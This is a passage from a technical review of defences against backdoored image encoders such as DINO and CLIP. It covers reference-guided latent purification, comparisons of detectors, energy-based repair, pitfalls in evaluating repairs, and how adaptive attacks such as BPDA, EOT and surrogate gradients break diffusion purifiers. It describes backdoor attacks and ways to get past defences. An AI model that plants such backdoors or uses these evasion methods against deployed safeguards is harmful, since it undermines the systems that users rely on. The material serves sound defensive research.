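Chen and colleagues tested two victim encoders, DINO, which learns from pictures alone, and CLIP. They planted seven different backdoors in DINO, while CLIP had two. The references were DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general kind as CLIP. Each victim was therefore closely related to one of the references, which may have made agreement easier. They trained the purifier on ImageNet pictures that had not been available for poisoning, and also tested it on ImageNet.

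Across the seven attacks on DINO, as noted earlier, average poisoned accuracy rose from 0.60% to 66.49% and average attack success fell from 99.18% to 3.43%. Clean accuracy also rose by about two points. Results varied widely between attacks. The table also shows ZIP, the blur-and-restore defence.

| Attack | Poisoned accuracy, ZIP | Poisoned accuracy, Platonic | Attack success, Platonic | Detection AUC, Platonic |
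|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor and CorruptEncoder (average) | under 0.1% | 74.0% | 0.20% | 0.99 |
| CTRL | 57.20% | 64.65% | 1.98% | 0.99 |
| BLTO | 63.93% | 55.80% | 3.31% | 0.84 |
| Noisy-Alignment | 0.07% | 49.55% | 18.15% | 0.95 |
| BadEncoder | 0.07% | 74.44% | 0.16% | 0.84 |
| DRUPE | 0.07% | 72.91% | 0.03% | 0.99 |

BadEncoder and DRUPE test this question most directly. Both attacks train the encoder to place triggered pictures close to the target class, and DRUPE also matches the distribution of triggered latents to that of clean ones, so that they look normal. The defence still recovered the right label for almost three-quarters of the triggered pictures, within about five points of its average accuracy on clean pictures.

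The Platonic defence did worst on Noisy-Alignment, an attack that several of the same researchers had published in 2025. Fewer than half of the triggered pictures got their true label, and almost a fifth still got the attacker's. ZIP failed completely on five of the seven attacks but beat the Platonic defence on BLTO, which uses an optimised trigger. Blurring seems to destroy that trigger and the frequency pattern used by CTRL, but not the other triggers.

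For the two CLIP attacks, average poisoned accuracy rose from 0.40% to 54.80% and attack success fell from 98.80% to zero. Clean accuracy also rose, from roughly 52% to 64.03%. Clean pictures contain no trigger to remove, so this gain evidently comes from information in the references that the poisoned CLIP encoder missed or represented badly.

It is unclear how much the source latent contributes to the result. In a run with four clean references, clean and poisoned accuracy were both 62.5%, as one would expect if the purifier made little use of it. The 18% attack success on Noisy-Alignment shows that the corrupted latent still has some influence in other cases. Testing a purifier that uses only the references would answer this, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a test.

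The same system also helps against adversarial perturbations. Its poisoned accuracy averaged 63.68%, compared with 55.42% for ZIP, and its clean accuracy was 78.6%, compared with ZIP's 67.99%. The references also receive the perturbed image, but a perturbation computed to mislead one encoder often has less effect on another. These attacks did not target the references or the purifier.

### Comparison with other defences

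The Platonic defence's main advantage is in purification. For each type of attack, at least one other method is better at detection, but each of those methods does badly on some other type. The table gives average AUC.

| Detector | Seven backdoors in DINO | Two backdoors in CLIP | Five adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomp | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Beatrix | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| DetectCLIP | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
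| DeDe | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Platonic | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

He, Zhang and colleagues introduced Decomp in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*. They split a latent into the contributions of individual image patches and network components, and found that different attacks infect different components. This requires access to the encoder's internals, whereas the Platonic defence needs only its outputs. Decomp also repaired almost nothing in these tests, with attack success on DINO staying at 99.31%.

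DetectCLIP looks for unusual density around a latent. It was perfect on CLIP but below chance on DINO, where it tended to rate triggered pictures as more normal than clean ones. On Noisy-Alignment its AUC was 0.00, so it separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) explain in *DEFUSE*, a later paper from the same group, that the density pattern DetectCLIP relies on does not appear when attackers backdoor image-only encoders of this type.

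*DeDe* (2024) decodes a picture from the latent and compares it with the input. Its low scores may be partly due to the test conditions. *DEFUSE* reports that DeDe was designed for 64×64-pixel pictures and decodes much worse ones at 224×224.

*DEFUSE* also generates a picture from the suspect latent, but checks the picture's content. It fine-tunes a pretrained image generator to turn latents into pictures, then uses DINOv2 as a reference to compare the generated picture with the original. If the latent for a stop sign with a sticker on it produces a picture of a speed-limit sign, the two pictures will not match. Even against DRUPE, the detector scored 0.81 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

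The team also used the generator as a purifier, replacing the suspicious picture with a regenerated one. On CLIP, this cut attack success from 95.2% to 8.0% for one attack and from 88.9% to zero for BadCLIP, but poisoned accuracy reached only 22.0% and 28.4%. The generator seldom recovers the true content, plausibly because it is guided by the corrupted latent. The Platonic purifier, which is guided by the references, averaged 54.80% on the same two kinds of attack, though with a different version of CLIP.

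### Choosing a solver

The results depended heavily on the solver used to move the latent. Chen and colleagues compared several solvers on two attacks, CLIP-Backdoor and Noisy-Alignment. Langevin dynamics was ineffective even with 800 network evaluations per picture. Ten Heun steps gave the best result, an average poisoned accuracy of 60.3%, with only 36 evaluations per picture.

The paper doesn't explain why Langevin dynamics failed. In the one-dimensional example, small random steps would leave the latent in the wrong valley for a very long time, while a pass that starts at a high noise level can cross to the right one. This persistence helped Hill and colleagues, whose long chains kept a horse looking like a horse, but it is a handicap when the latent starts in the wrong class. The paper's Langevin sampler is also "anchored", and an anchor at the corrupted latent would make escape even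 harder.

Very short runs take less compute but are less reliable. Two steps of simpler solvers were enough for CLIP-Backdoor, but on Noisy-Alignment they left poisoned accuracy at 11.2%. For the main experiments, the researchers chose 20 Heun steps, which they call a conservative default.

The purifier's transformer has roughly 340 million weights, about four times as many as the encoder it protects. It still takes fairly little compute to run because it processes only three tokens, compared with the encoder's 197. By a rough count of multiplications, 36 evaluations take about as much compute as two passes through the encoder. The two reference encoders add the equivalent of about two more passes.

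### Training the detector and purifier together

Since both networks have the same design, Chen and colleagues tested whether one could do both jobs. A network trained as a denoiser transferred well to detection, reaching an AUC above 0.995 even with its transformer frozen. Transfer in the other direction worked less well, especially without further training, because purification requires determining what the right latent would be, while detection only requires finding that two latents disagree.

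Training one network on both losses from the start gave mixed results for purification:

| Attack | Training | Poisoned accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Backdoor | Separate | 55.4% | 0.0% |
| CLIP-Backdoor | Joint | 51.4% | – |
| Noisy-Alignment | Separate | 45.8% | 18.2% |
| Noisy-Alignment | Joint | 59.6% | 4.2% |

Joint training did four points worse than the separate purifier on the easier attack and almost 14 points better on the harder one. Both used the same references, so the references must have contained the information needed to repair many of the Noisy-Alignment latents that the separate purifier got wrong. Two attacks are too few to show that joint training is better in general.

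Separately trained detectors score surprisingly high in this test, with 0.9999 on CLIP-Backdoor and 0.9988 on Noisy-Alignment, compared with 0.95 on both in the main results. One possible reason is that this test measured detection on shuffled latents, as it did the energy gap listed beside the scores. If so, triggered pictures are harder to detect than the mismatches used in training, which is the case the propositions leave open.

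### Captions as references

Chen and colleagues also trained a version that uses a caption, encoded by SigLIP2's text encoder, in place of the reference pictures' latents. They trained it on captioned photographs from the web. ImageNet has no captions, so they had to supply captions for the tests.

One set of captions used templates such as "a photo of a stop sign", filled in with each picture's true label. With these captions, accuracy on the BadCLIP encoder was about 87%, compared with roughly 64% for image references on clean pictures. But the captions contain the answer, so the purifier only has to move the latent to the class named in the text, and a defender who already knew that class would not need a classifier.

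Machine-written captions are a fairer test. Four vision-language models were asked to describe the picture in one short sentence. With captions from three of them, clean accuracy on BadCLIP was about 43% to 49% and poisoned accuracy was about 36% to 45%. These results are well below those with image references, but the poisoned accuracy is far above the undefended encoder's, which was close to zero.

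Short captions leave out much of the detail that ImageNet tests. Many of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and a caption like "a dog lying on grass" omits the breed. More detailed captions might help, but *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect limits. It repeated the comparison between image and language models with far more data. The two kinds of model shared 13.5% of each picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures, but only 0.8% among 15 million, while agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable.

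Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details within them differently, and that richer captions do not eliminate this difference. A caption can therefore probably help the purifier distinguish a traffic sign from a dog, but it would have to include the sign's name to help distinguish one sign from another.

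## What task-relevant content is lost when a trigger is removed?

A purifier receives only the corrupted latent, in which the trigger's effect and the picture's own content are already mixed. A simple energy shrinks both by the same factor, and a latent with a single component is enough to show it. Let clean latents have mean $m$ and spread $s$, and let $o$ be the observed value, the one that the encoder returned. Descending the energy of the clean data alone would end at $m$, so the defender adds an anchor, a second term that penalises distance from $o$:

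$$E(z)=\frac{(z-m)^2}{2s^2}+\frac{(z-o)^2}{2t^2}.$$

A small $t$ ties the result closely to the observed value. At the minimum the slopes of the two terms cancel, so $(z-m)/s^2+(z-o)/t^2=0$, which gives

$$z^*=m+w\,(o-m),\qquad w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}.$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the latent's distance from the mean that survives. Now suppose the observed value is the true content $c$ plus a shift $d$ from the trigger. Then

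$$z^*-m=w\,(c-m)+w\,d.$$

If $m=0$ and a trigger shifts every latent by 4, the defender needs $w=\tfrac14$ to cut the shift to 1, which also leaves only a quarter of the content. Two pictures with contents of 2 and −2 have observed values of 6 and 2. Purification moves them to 1.5 and 0.5, so the distance between them falls from 4 to 1. Changing $s$ or $t$ does not help, because both affect the result only through $w$. The same conflict exists in pixel space, where Nie and colleagues point out that noise first removes small local structures and eventually the features that determine the label.

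### Two ways to keep more of the content

One way to limit this loss is to use an energy that is steeper along the trigger's direction than along the directions that carry content. With $t=1$, a spread of 0.5 along the trigger's direction gives $w=0.2$, and a spread of 3 along a content direction gives $w=0.9$. The trigger's shift of 4 then falls to 0.8, while the content keeps 90% of its distance from the mean.

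This works only if clean latents vary little in the direction of the shift. A backdoor that moves stop signs into the speed-limit cluster shifts them along the direction that separates the two classes. Clean latents vary widely in that direction, so $s$ is large there. If a defender made the energy steep in that direction anyway, descending it would push clean stop signs and speed-limit signs together.

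The other way out is to move $m$. A conditional energy replaces the single mean with a separate prediction for each picture, based on trusted encoders. Let $e=c-m$ be the part of the content that this prediction misses. The error after purification is

$$z^*-c=w\,d-(1-w)\,e.$$

If the prediction is perfect, $e$ is zero, and the defender can set $w=0$ and remove the whole shift at no cost. Otherwise there is still a trade-off, but a milder one. If the misses average zero, have a typical size of $e$ and are unrelated to the shift, the mean squared error is $w^2d^2+(1-w)^2e^2$, which is smallest at

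$$w=\frac{e^2}{d^2+e^2}.$$

For $d=4$ and $e=0.5$, the best weight on the observed latent is about 0.015, so the purifier should rely almost entirely on the prediction.

For a clean picture, $d=0$ and the best weight is 1, which leaves the latent unchanged. No fixed weight suits both clean and triggered pictures, so a purifier that treats all pictures alike also removes detail from clean ones. Like *BadActs*, *TrojanDec* (2025), a defence for encoders trained without labels, avoids much of this loss by restoring only the pictures that its detector flags.

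### Lower attack success without recovery

Chen and colleagues tried descending a different kind of energy, which penalises a latent for failing to describe its own picture. They borrowed the decoder from *DeDe*, the earlier detector. The decoder receives the latent and a few visible patches of the picture, and fills in the hidden patches. If the latent describes a speed-limit sign and the picture shows a stop sign, the filled-in patches should be wrong. The energy is the average squared error on the hidden pixels,

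$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(x,z)=\mathbb E_M\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\,\big\|M\odot\big(x-g(x_{\text{vis}},z)\big)\big\|^2\right],$$

where $g$ is the decoder, $x_{\text{vis}}$ is the visible part of the picture, and $M$ selects the hidden pixels. The researchers trained the decoder on 100,000 clean ImageNet pictures and then froze it. During purification they changed only the latent, using the optimiser Adam and a new random choice of hidden patches at every step.

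The test used a DINO encoder with the BadEncoder backdoor, whose trigger was a 50×50-pixel patch. The table shows the results after 100 steps on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 88.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 85.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 74.7% | 97.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 66.9% | 73.3% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 47.4% | 22.5% | 0.1% |
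| 5.0 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a rate of 1.0, the attack success rate fell by more than three-quarters, but almost none of the triggered pictures got their true label. About 77% of them moved from the attacker's class to another wrong class. Stopping earlier did not help. After five steps at the same rate, clean accuracy had fallen to 81.7% and the attack still succeeded every time. After 20 steps, clean accuracy was 67.0% and the attack success rate was 79.0%.

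The results on two backdoored CLIP encoders were similar, although the steps in CLIP's latent space had to be much smaller. With 100 steps at a rate of 0.1, attack success fell from 99.5% to 22.1% for CLIP-Backdoor and from 97.9% to 10.7% for BadCLIP. Clean accuracy fell from 50.0% to 14.8% and from 47.2% to 16.4%, respectively. The highest poisoned accuracy in either sweep was 1.7%, at a setting where the attack still succeeded 82.5% of the time.

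Chen and colleagues conclude that this energy can move a latent away from the attacker's target but contains no information about where the latent should go instead. Pixel error is a poor guide to the class, because a latent can reduce it by describing colours and textures better, and because the decoder also has to reproduce the sticker. The optimiser, Adam, may have added to the damage, since it rescales each component's step to roughly the learning rate and can therefore move a clean latent a long way even when the energy is nearly flat.

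A low attack success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. A program that picked one of the 1,000 classes at random would have an attack success rate of 0.1%, lower than that of nearly every defence that works. The bottom row of the table is close to this case.

### Restoring the latent or predicting a new one

The conditional purifier recovers the right label for most triggered pictures, either by correcting the source latent or by mostly ignoring it and predicting a new one from the references. In the anchored example, a weight near 1 means the purifier is correcting the source latent, and a weight near 0 means it is predicting a new one.

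For a Gaussian, the weight follows from the equation that the purifier uses to move the latent. Suppose that, once the references are known, the source latent has mean $m$ and remaining spread $v$. The best denoiser then returns $m+\frac{v^2}{v^2+\sigma^2}(s-m)$, where $s$ now stands for the source latent, and the purifier's equation becomes

$$\frac{ds}{d\sigma}=\frac{\sigma}{v^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-m).$$

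Its solution is that $s-m$ stays proportional to $\sqrt{v^2+\sigma^2}$ throughout. Over a full run from the largest noise level $\sigma_{\max}$ down to zero, the distance from $m$ shrinks by the factor

$$w=\frac{v}{\sqrt{v^2+\sigma_{\max}^2}}.$$

With $v=0.5$, a run that starts at noise level 1 keeps 45% of the distance, one that starts at 5 keeps 10%, and one that starts at 50 keeps 1%. Because $\sigma_{\max}$ is unknown, the formula can't be used to determine which case applies, but the results of Chen and colleagues give some indication.

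Several results suggest that the repair predicts a latent rather than restoring the original. Clean accuracy on the CLIP encoders rose by about 12 points, which perfect restoration could not achieve because it would give each clean picture the same label as the original encoder. In a separate test with four references, the repaired latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.683 with the originals, so the direction of the repaired latent accounts for about 47% of the original's squared length.

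In some runs of the same test, some references received the triggered picture. Across all 16 combinations of references given clean or triggered pictures, clean and poisoned accuracy differed by at most 0.7 points, even when both were close to zero. Whether the source latent itself was clean or corrupted apparently made almost no difference.

The main experiments used two references, and their results look different. On the DINO encoders, the gap between clean and poisoned accuracy varied from about 3 points for BadEncoder to about 28 for Noisy-Alignment. If the purifier had relied on the references alone, the gap would vary this much only if some triggers disturbed the references much more than others. More probably, the corrupted source latent still influenced the result. The balance between restoration and prediction may depend on the number of references, since better references leave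 a smaller $v$ and so a smaller $w$.

### When the references lack a detail

Prediction can recover only information that the references encode. Suppose a company's encoder distinguishes speed limits of 30 and 80 with one component of its latent, which is −1 for 30 and +1 for 80, while the references detect a speed-limit sign but represent both numbers alike. The best prediction for this component is then 0 for both signs. With $w=0.1$, a clean 30 sign ends up at −0.1 and a clean 80 sign at 0.1. A classifier with its boundary at zero still gets both right, though with little margin. If a trigger shifts the 30 sign by 4, the purifier removes nine-tenths of the shift, but the remaining 0.4 brings the purified value to 0.3, and the classifier reads the sign as 80.

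The ImageNet tests provide little evidence about this case, because the references were general-purpose encoders and ImageNet's classes are everyday objects and animals that such encoders represent well. An encoder for medical scans or factory parts could easily represent details that no public encoder does. The drop in accuracy with machine-written captions, described earlier, gives some idea of how much an incomplete reference can reduce accuracy.

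The tests also measure only classification. A classifier gives the right answer as long as the latent falls on the correct side of a few boundaries, so it may work without the half of the latent that the purifier fails to reproduce. The same loss could do more harm to an image-search tool, which ranks pictures by the similarity of their whole latents.

If the purifier mostly predicts the latent from trusted encoders, it may not be necessary to keep running the suspect encoder. There is still reason to keep its latent format, because existing tools depend on it and a search company may have stored millions of latents in that format.

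Running the encoder is worthwhile if its latents contain useful detail that the references lack. A full purifier would remove much of that detail, so the defender needs a way to keep it on clean pictures. Repairing only flagged pictures does this. Another option is to adjust how strongly the references steer the purifier. With $a$ as the guidance strength, Chen and colleagues compute the score as

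$$\text{score}=\text{score without references}+a\,\big(\text{score with references}-\text{score without references}\big).$$

At $a=0$ the purifier ignores the references, and values above 1 exaggerate their influence. The team used $a=1$ and did not report how accuracy changes with other values. Training the denoiser to support this control made it slightly less accurate than training it only with references.

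### Separate energies for removal and preservation

A method from image generation makes the trade-off explicit by using one energy to remove content and another to preserve it. Ahn, Yoon and Baik (2026), in *EGLOCE*, try to stop the image generator Stable Diffusion from producing unwanted content such as nudity, without retraining it. The generator turns noise into a picture over 50 steps, and at each step it can estimate the finished picture. CLIP then compares that estimate with two texts, a description $c$ of the unwanted concept and the user's prompt $p$. If $f$ is the CLIP latent of the estimated picture, and $f$, $c$ and $p$ all have length one, the two energies are

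$$E_{\text{rep}}=\langle f,c\rangle,\qquad E_{\text{ret}}=-\langle f,p\rangle .$$

The repelling energy is low when the picture does not resemble the unwanted concept, and the retaining energy is low when it matches the prompt. The method descends both together:

$$z\leftarrow z-\lambda_{\text{rep}}\nabla_z E_{\text{rep}}-\lambda_{\text{ret}}\nabla_z E_{\text{ret}},$$

with weights of 10 and 5. It makes three such updates per generation step, but only in the middle of the run. Changes near the start could distort the whole picture, and changes near the end had little effect.

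The weights matter when the prompt and the concept overlap. If $f$ could move freely, the combined update would push it in the direction $5p-10c$, changing its match with the prompt in proportion to $5-10\langle p,c\rangle$. This change is negative whenever the two texts have a cosine similarity above 0.5, so the update makes the picture fit the user's request less well despite the retaining term. A larger retaining weight would prevent this but would leave more of the unwanted concept.

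Ahn and colleagues measured the effect of the retaining term by adding their method to SAFREE, an existing filter, and testing it on two sets of prompts designed to produce nudity. Attack success is the share of prompts that still produced nudity. FID measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Attack success, first set | Attack success, second set | FID | Match with prompt (CLIP) |
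|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE alone | 40.0% | 52.9% | 20.68 | 30.70 |
| With repelling energy only | 32.7% | 47.3% | 20.06 | 30.37 |
| With both energies | 36.0% | 49.6% | 19.85 | 31.38 |

Adding the retaining term reduced protection by about three points on the first set and two on the second, but pictures matched ordinary prompts better. The gain in prompt match is weaker evidence than it looks, because CLIP is used to compute both the energy and the score. FID does not have this problem, but it improved only slightly. Increasing the number of updates per step from three to seven reduced attack success to 26.7% and 44.5% and improved both quality scores, but generation took longer and some pictures had visible defects.

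Other results show that an energy can fall without achieving its purpose. In tests of removing Van Gogh's style, adding the method to two of the four existing filters left the style recognisable in every picture. CLIP responds mainly to what a picture shows and much less to brushstrokes. In some nudity tests, the CLIP score fell although the picture hardly changed, because the update had in effect found an adversarial perturbation against CLIP. The DeDe decoder had a similar weakness, since its energy also measured something only loosely related to the content that mattered.

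A backdoor defender could use only part of the same design, because the repelling energy requires a description of what to remove and the defender usually doesn't know the trigger. If the defender knew the attacker's target class, the purifier could push latents away from it, but that would also damage clean pictures of that class. The defender could still use the retaining energy, which requires no knowledge of the attack and corresponds to the references in a conditional purifier.

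### Losses that average accuracy hides

Two papers from 2026 show that the drop in clean accuracy, the usual measure of lost content, can be misleading. Both study defences that repair a model's weights, but their criticisms also apply to purification.

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared each class's accuracy before and after repair. Following the usual criteria, it considered only repaired models with attack success of at most 10% and chose the one with the highest clean accuracy. Some classes still lost a lot of accuracy. The table gives four examples, where GTSRB is again the set of traffic signs.

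| Data | Backdoor | Repair method | Change in average clean accuracy | Largest loss in one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | D3 | +0.72 points | 25.00 points |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | ANP | +2.20 points | 16.67 points |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | ANP | −1.91 points | 52.00 points |
| GTSRB | Input-Aware | I-BAU | +0.69 points | 25.19 points |

Averaging over classes hides these losses. In a test with 100 equally common classes, a class that loses 52 points lowers the average by only 0.52 points. Gains in other classes can also outweigh the loss, which is why the average rose in three of the four examples. In the last row, a buyer who saw only the traffic-sign reader's overall accuracy would see a small improvement and not learn that it now misses one kind of sign far more often.

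Checking only the attacker's target class would not be enough, because in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, that class never had the largest loss. Different repair methods also tended to damage different classes, so a defender cannot make a short list of vulnerable classes in advance.

Some of the loss in the worst class is due to chance. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures per class. If a repair changed the outcome for a random 20 of them, with as many gains as losses on average, each class's accuracy would typically move by about 4.5 points, and the worst of the 100 classes would lose about 11. Reported losses of around 10 points may therefore be due to chance, but losses of 25 or 52 points are too large to be. Song and colleagues also report the average loss over the worst-affected fifth of classes, which depends less on any single class.

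A purifier could easily cause the same kind of damage, because an energy learned from clean data has little information about rare classes and may pull their latents toward common ones. Chen and colleagues report only overall clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a purifier could cause the model to misclassify every image in one class and still lower overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The other paper, *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), points out that the usual comparison covers only the backdoored model, before and after the defence. This comparison cannot separate the damage done by removing the backdoor from the effect the defence would have on any model. Xu, Xu and Zhu therefore also ran each defence on a twin model, trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to plant the backdoor.

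On CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack, seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth lowered it by 33 points. One of the seven, SAU, lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 1.39 points and the twin's by 2.70. Since the twin has no backdoor and lost more accuracy, SAU's reported loss cannot be attributed to removing a backdoor.

Xu and colleagues also found that a defence can appear to improve accuracy because the starting model was badly trained. In the benchmark they studied, the settings for three of the sixteen attacks never lowered the learning rate during training, so the backdoored models started with unusually low accuracy and defences that retrain the model seemed to improve it. On the twin for one of these attacks, WaNet, three such defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When the researchers corrected only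 the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

The 12-point gain in clean accuracy on the CLIP encoders may have a similar explanation. Those encoders were trained further on poisoned data, which may have lowered their accuracy before purification. A suitable twin would be the same public CLIP model given the same extra training without triggers. If the purifier also raised the twin's accuracy, the gain would come from better references rather than from removing the backdoor. If it lowered the twin's accuracy, the drop would measure the loss of task-relevant content when there is no trigger to remove.

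## Does purification hold against an attacker who knows about it?

Purifiers usually protect much less well against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and early tests often missed this. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) first attacked DiffPure using its designers' method of computing the attack's gradients, and the classifier still labelled 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When they used a better method against the same defence, accuracy fell to 47%.

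### How a purifier can hide its weaknesses

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker calculates how the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, changes with each pixel. Every pixel then moves a little in the direction that raises the loss, and any pixel that goes beyond the permitted limit moves back to it. A thorough attack repeats this about 200 times. If a purifier $P$ cleans the picture first, the attacker needs the gradient through both parts:

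$$\nabla_x\,\ell(P(x))=J_P(x)^{\top}g .$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss and $g$ is its gradient at the purified picture. The Jacobian $J_P$ is a table of how much each pixel of the purifier's output changes with each pixel of its input.

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient an attacker computes is missing, wrong or too noisy to lead to a perturbation that works. The attack then fails, so the defence looks strong even though a better search would break it.

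Many evaluators avoid computing the purifier's Jacobian, $J_P$, by using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the purifier normally but compute the gradient as if it had returned its input unchanged, which replaces $J_P$ with the identity. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), this assumes that purification brings attacked pictures close to clean ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, so BPDA works fairly well against them. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean pictures, and BPDA is much less effective against them.

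The earlier two-component latent shows how much the approximation can weaken an attack. Its energy is $\tfrac12z^2+\tfrac1{200}c^2$, so each descent step of size 0.1 multiplies $z$ by 0.9 and $c$ by 0.999. After 60 steps, 0.2% of any change to $z$ remains, compared with 94% of a change to $c$. Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 10 per unit of $z$ and by 1 per unit of $c$. An attacker using BPDA puts nearly all of a perturbation of length 1 into $z$, and the loss rises by 0.11. With the true Jacobian, the attacker would put nearly all of it into $c$ and raise the loss by 0.94.

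Random purifiers add another difficulty for the attacker, because each run gives a different gradient. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which runs the purifier several times on the same picture and averages the gradients. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1 and estimates from single runs have a standard deviation of 10 around it. PGD uses only the sign of the slope. One run gives the right sign 54% of the time, averaging 20 runs gives it 67% of the time, and averaging 400 runs gives it 98% of the time.

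Computing full gradients means working back through every step of the purifier. This normally requires storing every intermediate result, and a diffusion purifier can take several hundred steps. For DiffPure, Nie and colleagues saved memory by using the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps in reverse with a numerical solver. The solver introduces small errors, so the gradients are not exact.

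### The first adaptive tests

Yoon and colleagues tested their purifier on CIFAR-10 against several informed attackers, who could change each pixel by up to 8/255. They also tested a version that added no noise to the picture before purifying it.

| Attack | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.14% | 90.60% |
| BPDA | about 70% | 76.87% |
| BPDA, also following the score | 70.61% | 80.81% |
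| SPSA, using queries only | 80.80% | 47.6% |

For the noisy version, the BPDA attacks averaged each gradient over 15 noise draws. The attack in the third row also moved the picture along the score, toward higher density, so that the purifier would leave it unchanged, but this did not help the attacker.

SPSA estimates a slope from 1,280 queries, without using the purifier's internals, by nudging all pixels up or down at random and comparing the loss at opposite points. An attacker with access to the whole system can also query it, so a good gradient attack should do at least as much damage as SPSA. But without noise, SPSA brought accuracy 29 points lower than BPDA did, which is strong evidence that BPDA had missed the weakness.

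Adding noise raised accuracy under SPSA to 80.80%, but this could be because the defence improved or because the attack got worse. When each query uses a new noise draw, much of the difference between two queries comes from the noise, which makes SPSA's slope estimate unreliable.

In the same comparison, the long Langevin chains of Hill and colleagues scored 54.90%, also under BPDA with averaging. Lee and Kim repeat that figure but do not attack the chains through full gradients, so it is best read as an upper limit.

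Yoon and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that does not depend on any particular attack. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels when the purifier adds random noise of level $\sigma$. No perturbation with a total length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the most common label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. They used 100 noise draws per picture. If all 100 give the same label, $p_A$ is at least 97% with 95% confidence, and for $\sigma=0.25$ the guarantee reaches a length of about 0.47. A perturbation of 8/255 on every pixel has a length of 1.74. Covering that would require the wrong label to appear in fewer than two runs in a trillion, so the guarantee says almost nothing about the attacks in the table.

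### The 2023 re-evaluation

Lee and Kim re-tested several purifiers on CIFAR-10, using 512 random pictures and the same limit of 8/255. Their main attack took 200 PGD steps and averaged each gradient over 20 runs of the purifier. They computed gradients through the whole purifier when it fitted in memory. Otherwise, they computed them through a surrogate, a shorter version that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and then tested the resulting pictures on the real defence.

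| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues' purifier | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

GDMP is a diffusion purifier that pulls its result toward the input picture, and DISCO is a network that predicts clean pixel colours directly. Every defence in the table lost at least 33 points, and their ranking changed. GDMP beat Yoon and colleagues' purifier under BPDA but did worse than it under the stronger attack.

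AutoAttack, the usual benchmark for classifiers, was also too weak. Under it, DiffPure scored 63.60% and Yoon and colleagues' purifier scored 59.53%. The gap between AutoAttack and PGD was smaller when the attack limited the perturbation's total length to 0.5, where DiffPure scored 81.70% under AutoAttack and 79.45% under PGD.

One experiment shows how BPDA can mislead the designer of a defence as well as its users. Lee and Kim varied the pull toward the input in GDMP:

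| Pull toward the input | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Based on pixel error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Based on structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Someone who tested only with BPDA would choose the last row, which has the best clean accuracy and appears to lose almost no protection. The surrogate attack shows that it loses nearly all of it, because a purifier that reproduces its input faithfully also reproduces the perturbation.

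Purification also interfered with adversarial training, a defence that makes a classifier more robust by training it on attacked pictures. One such classifier scored 69.03% under attack without a purifier, 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier and 52.97% behind a purifier that used more noise. This may be because purified pictures differ from both the clean and the attacked pictures in the classifier's training set.

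Lee and Kim recommend attacking with PGD and EOT instead of AutoAttack, using gradients computed directly through the full defence. If there isn't enough memory for that, they prefer a surrogate to the adjoint method. A surrogate's gradients are still approximate, so an attack with exact gradients could do more damage.

They used these tests to design a better purifier, which purifies in eight rounds, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last. On CIFAR-10 it reached 55.82% accuracy under their attack, compared with 66.01% for an adversarially trained classifier of the same design. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it reached 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison. The ImageNet attack used only 20 PGD steps, so this small lead is less certain.

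### How much of the protection is randomness?

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, varied the share of fresh noise in each denoising step from none to all. Accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily as the share grew, and they concluded that more randomness makes a purifier more robust. But fresh noise also makes the attacker's gradients less reliable, so an attack that averages more gradients might remove part of the gain.

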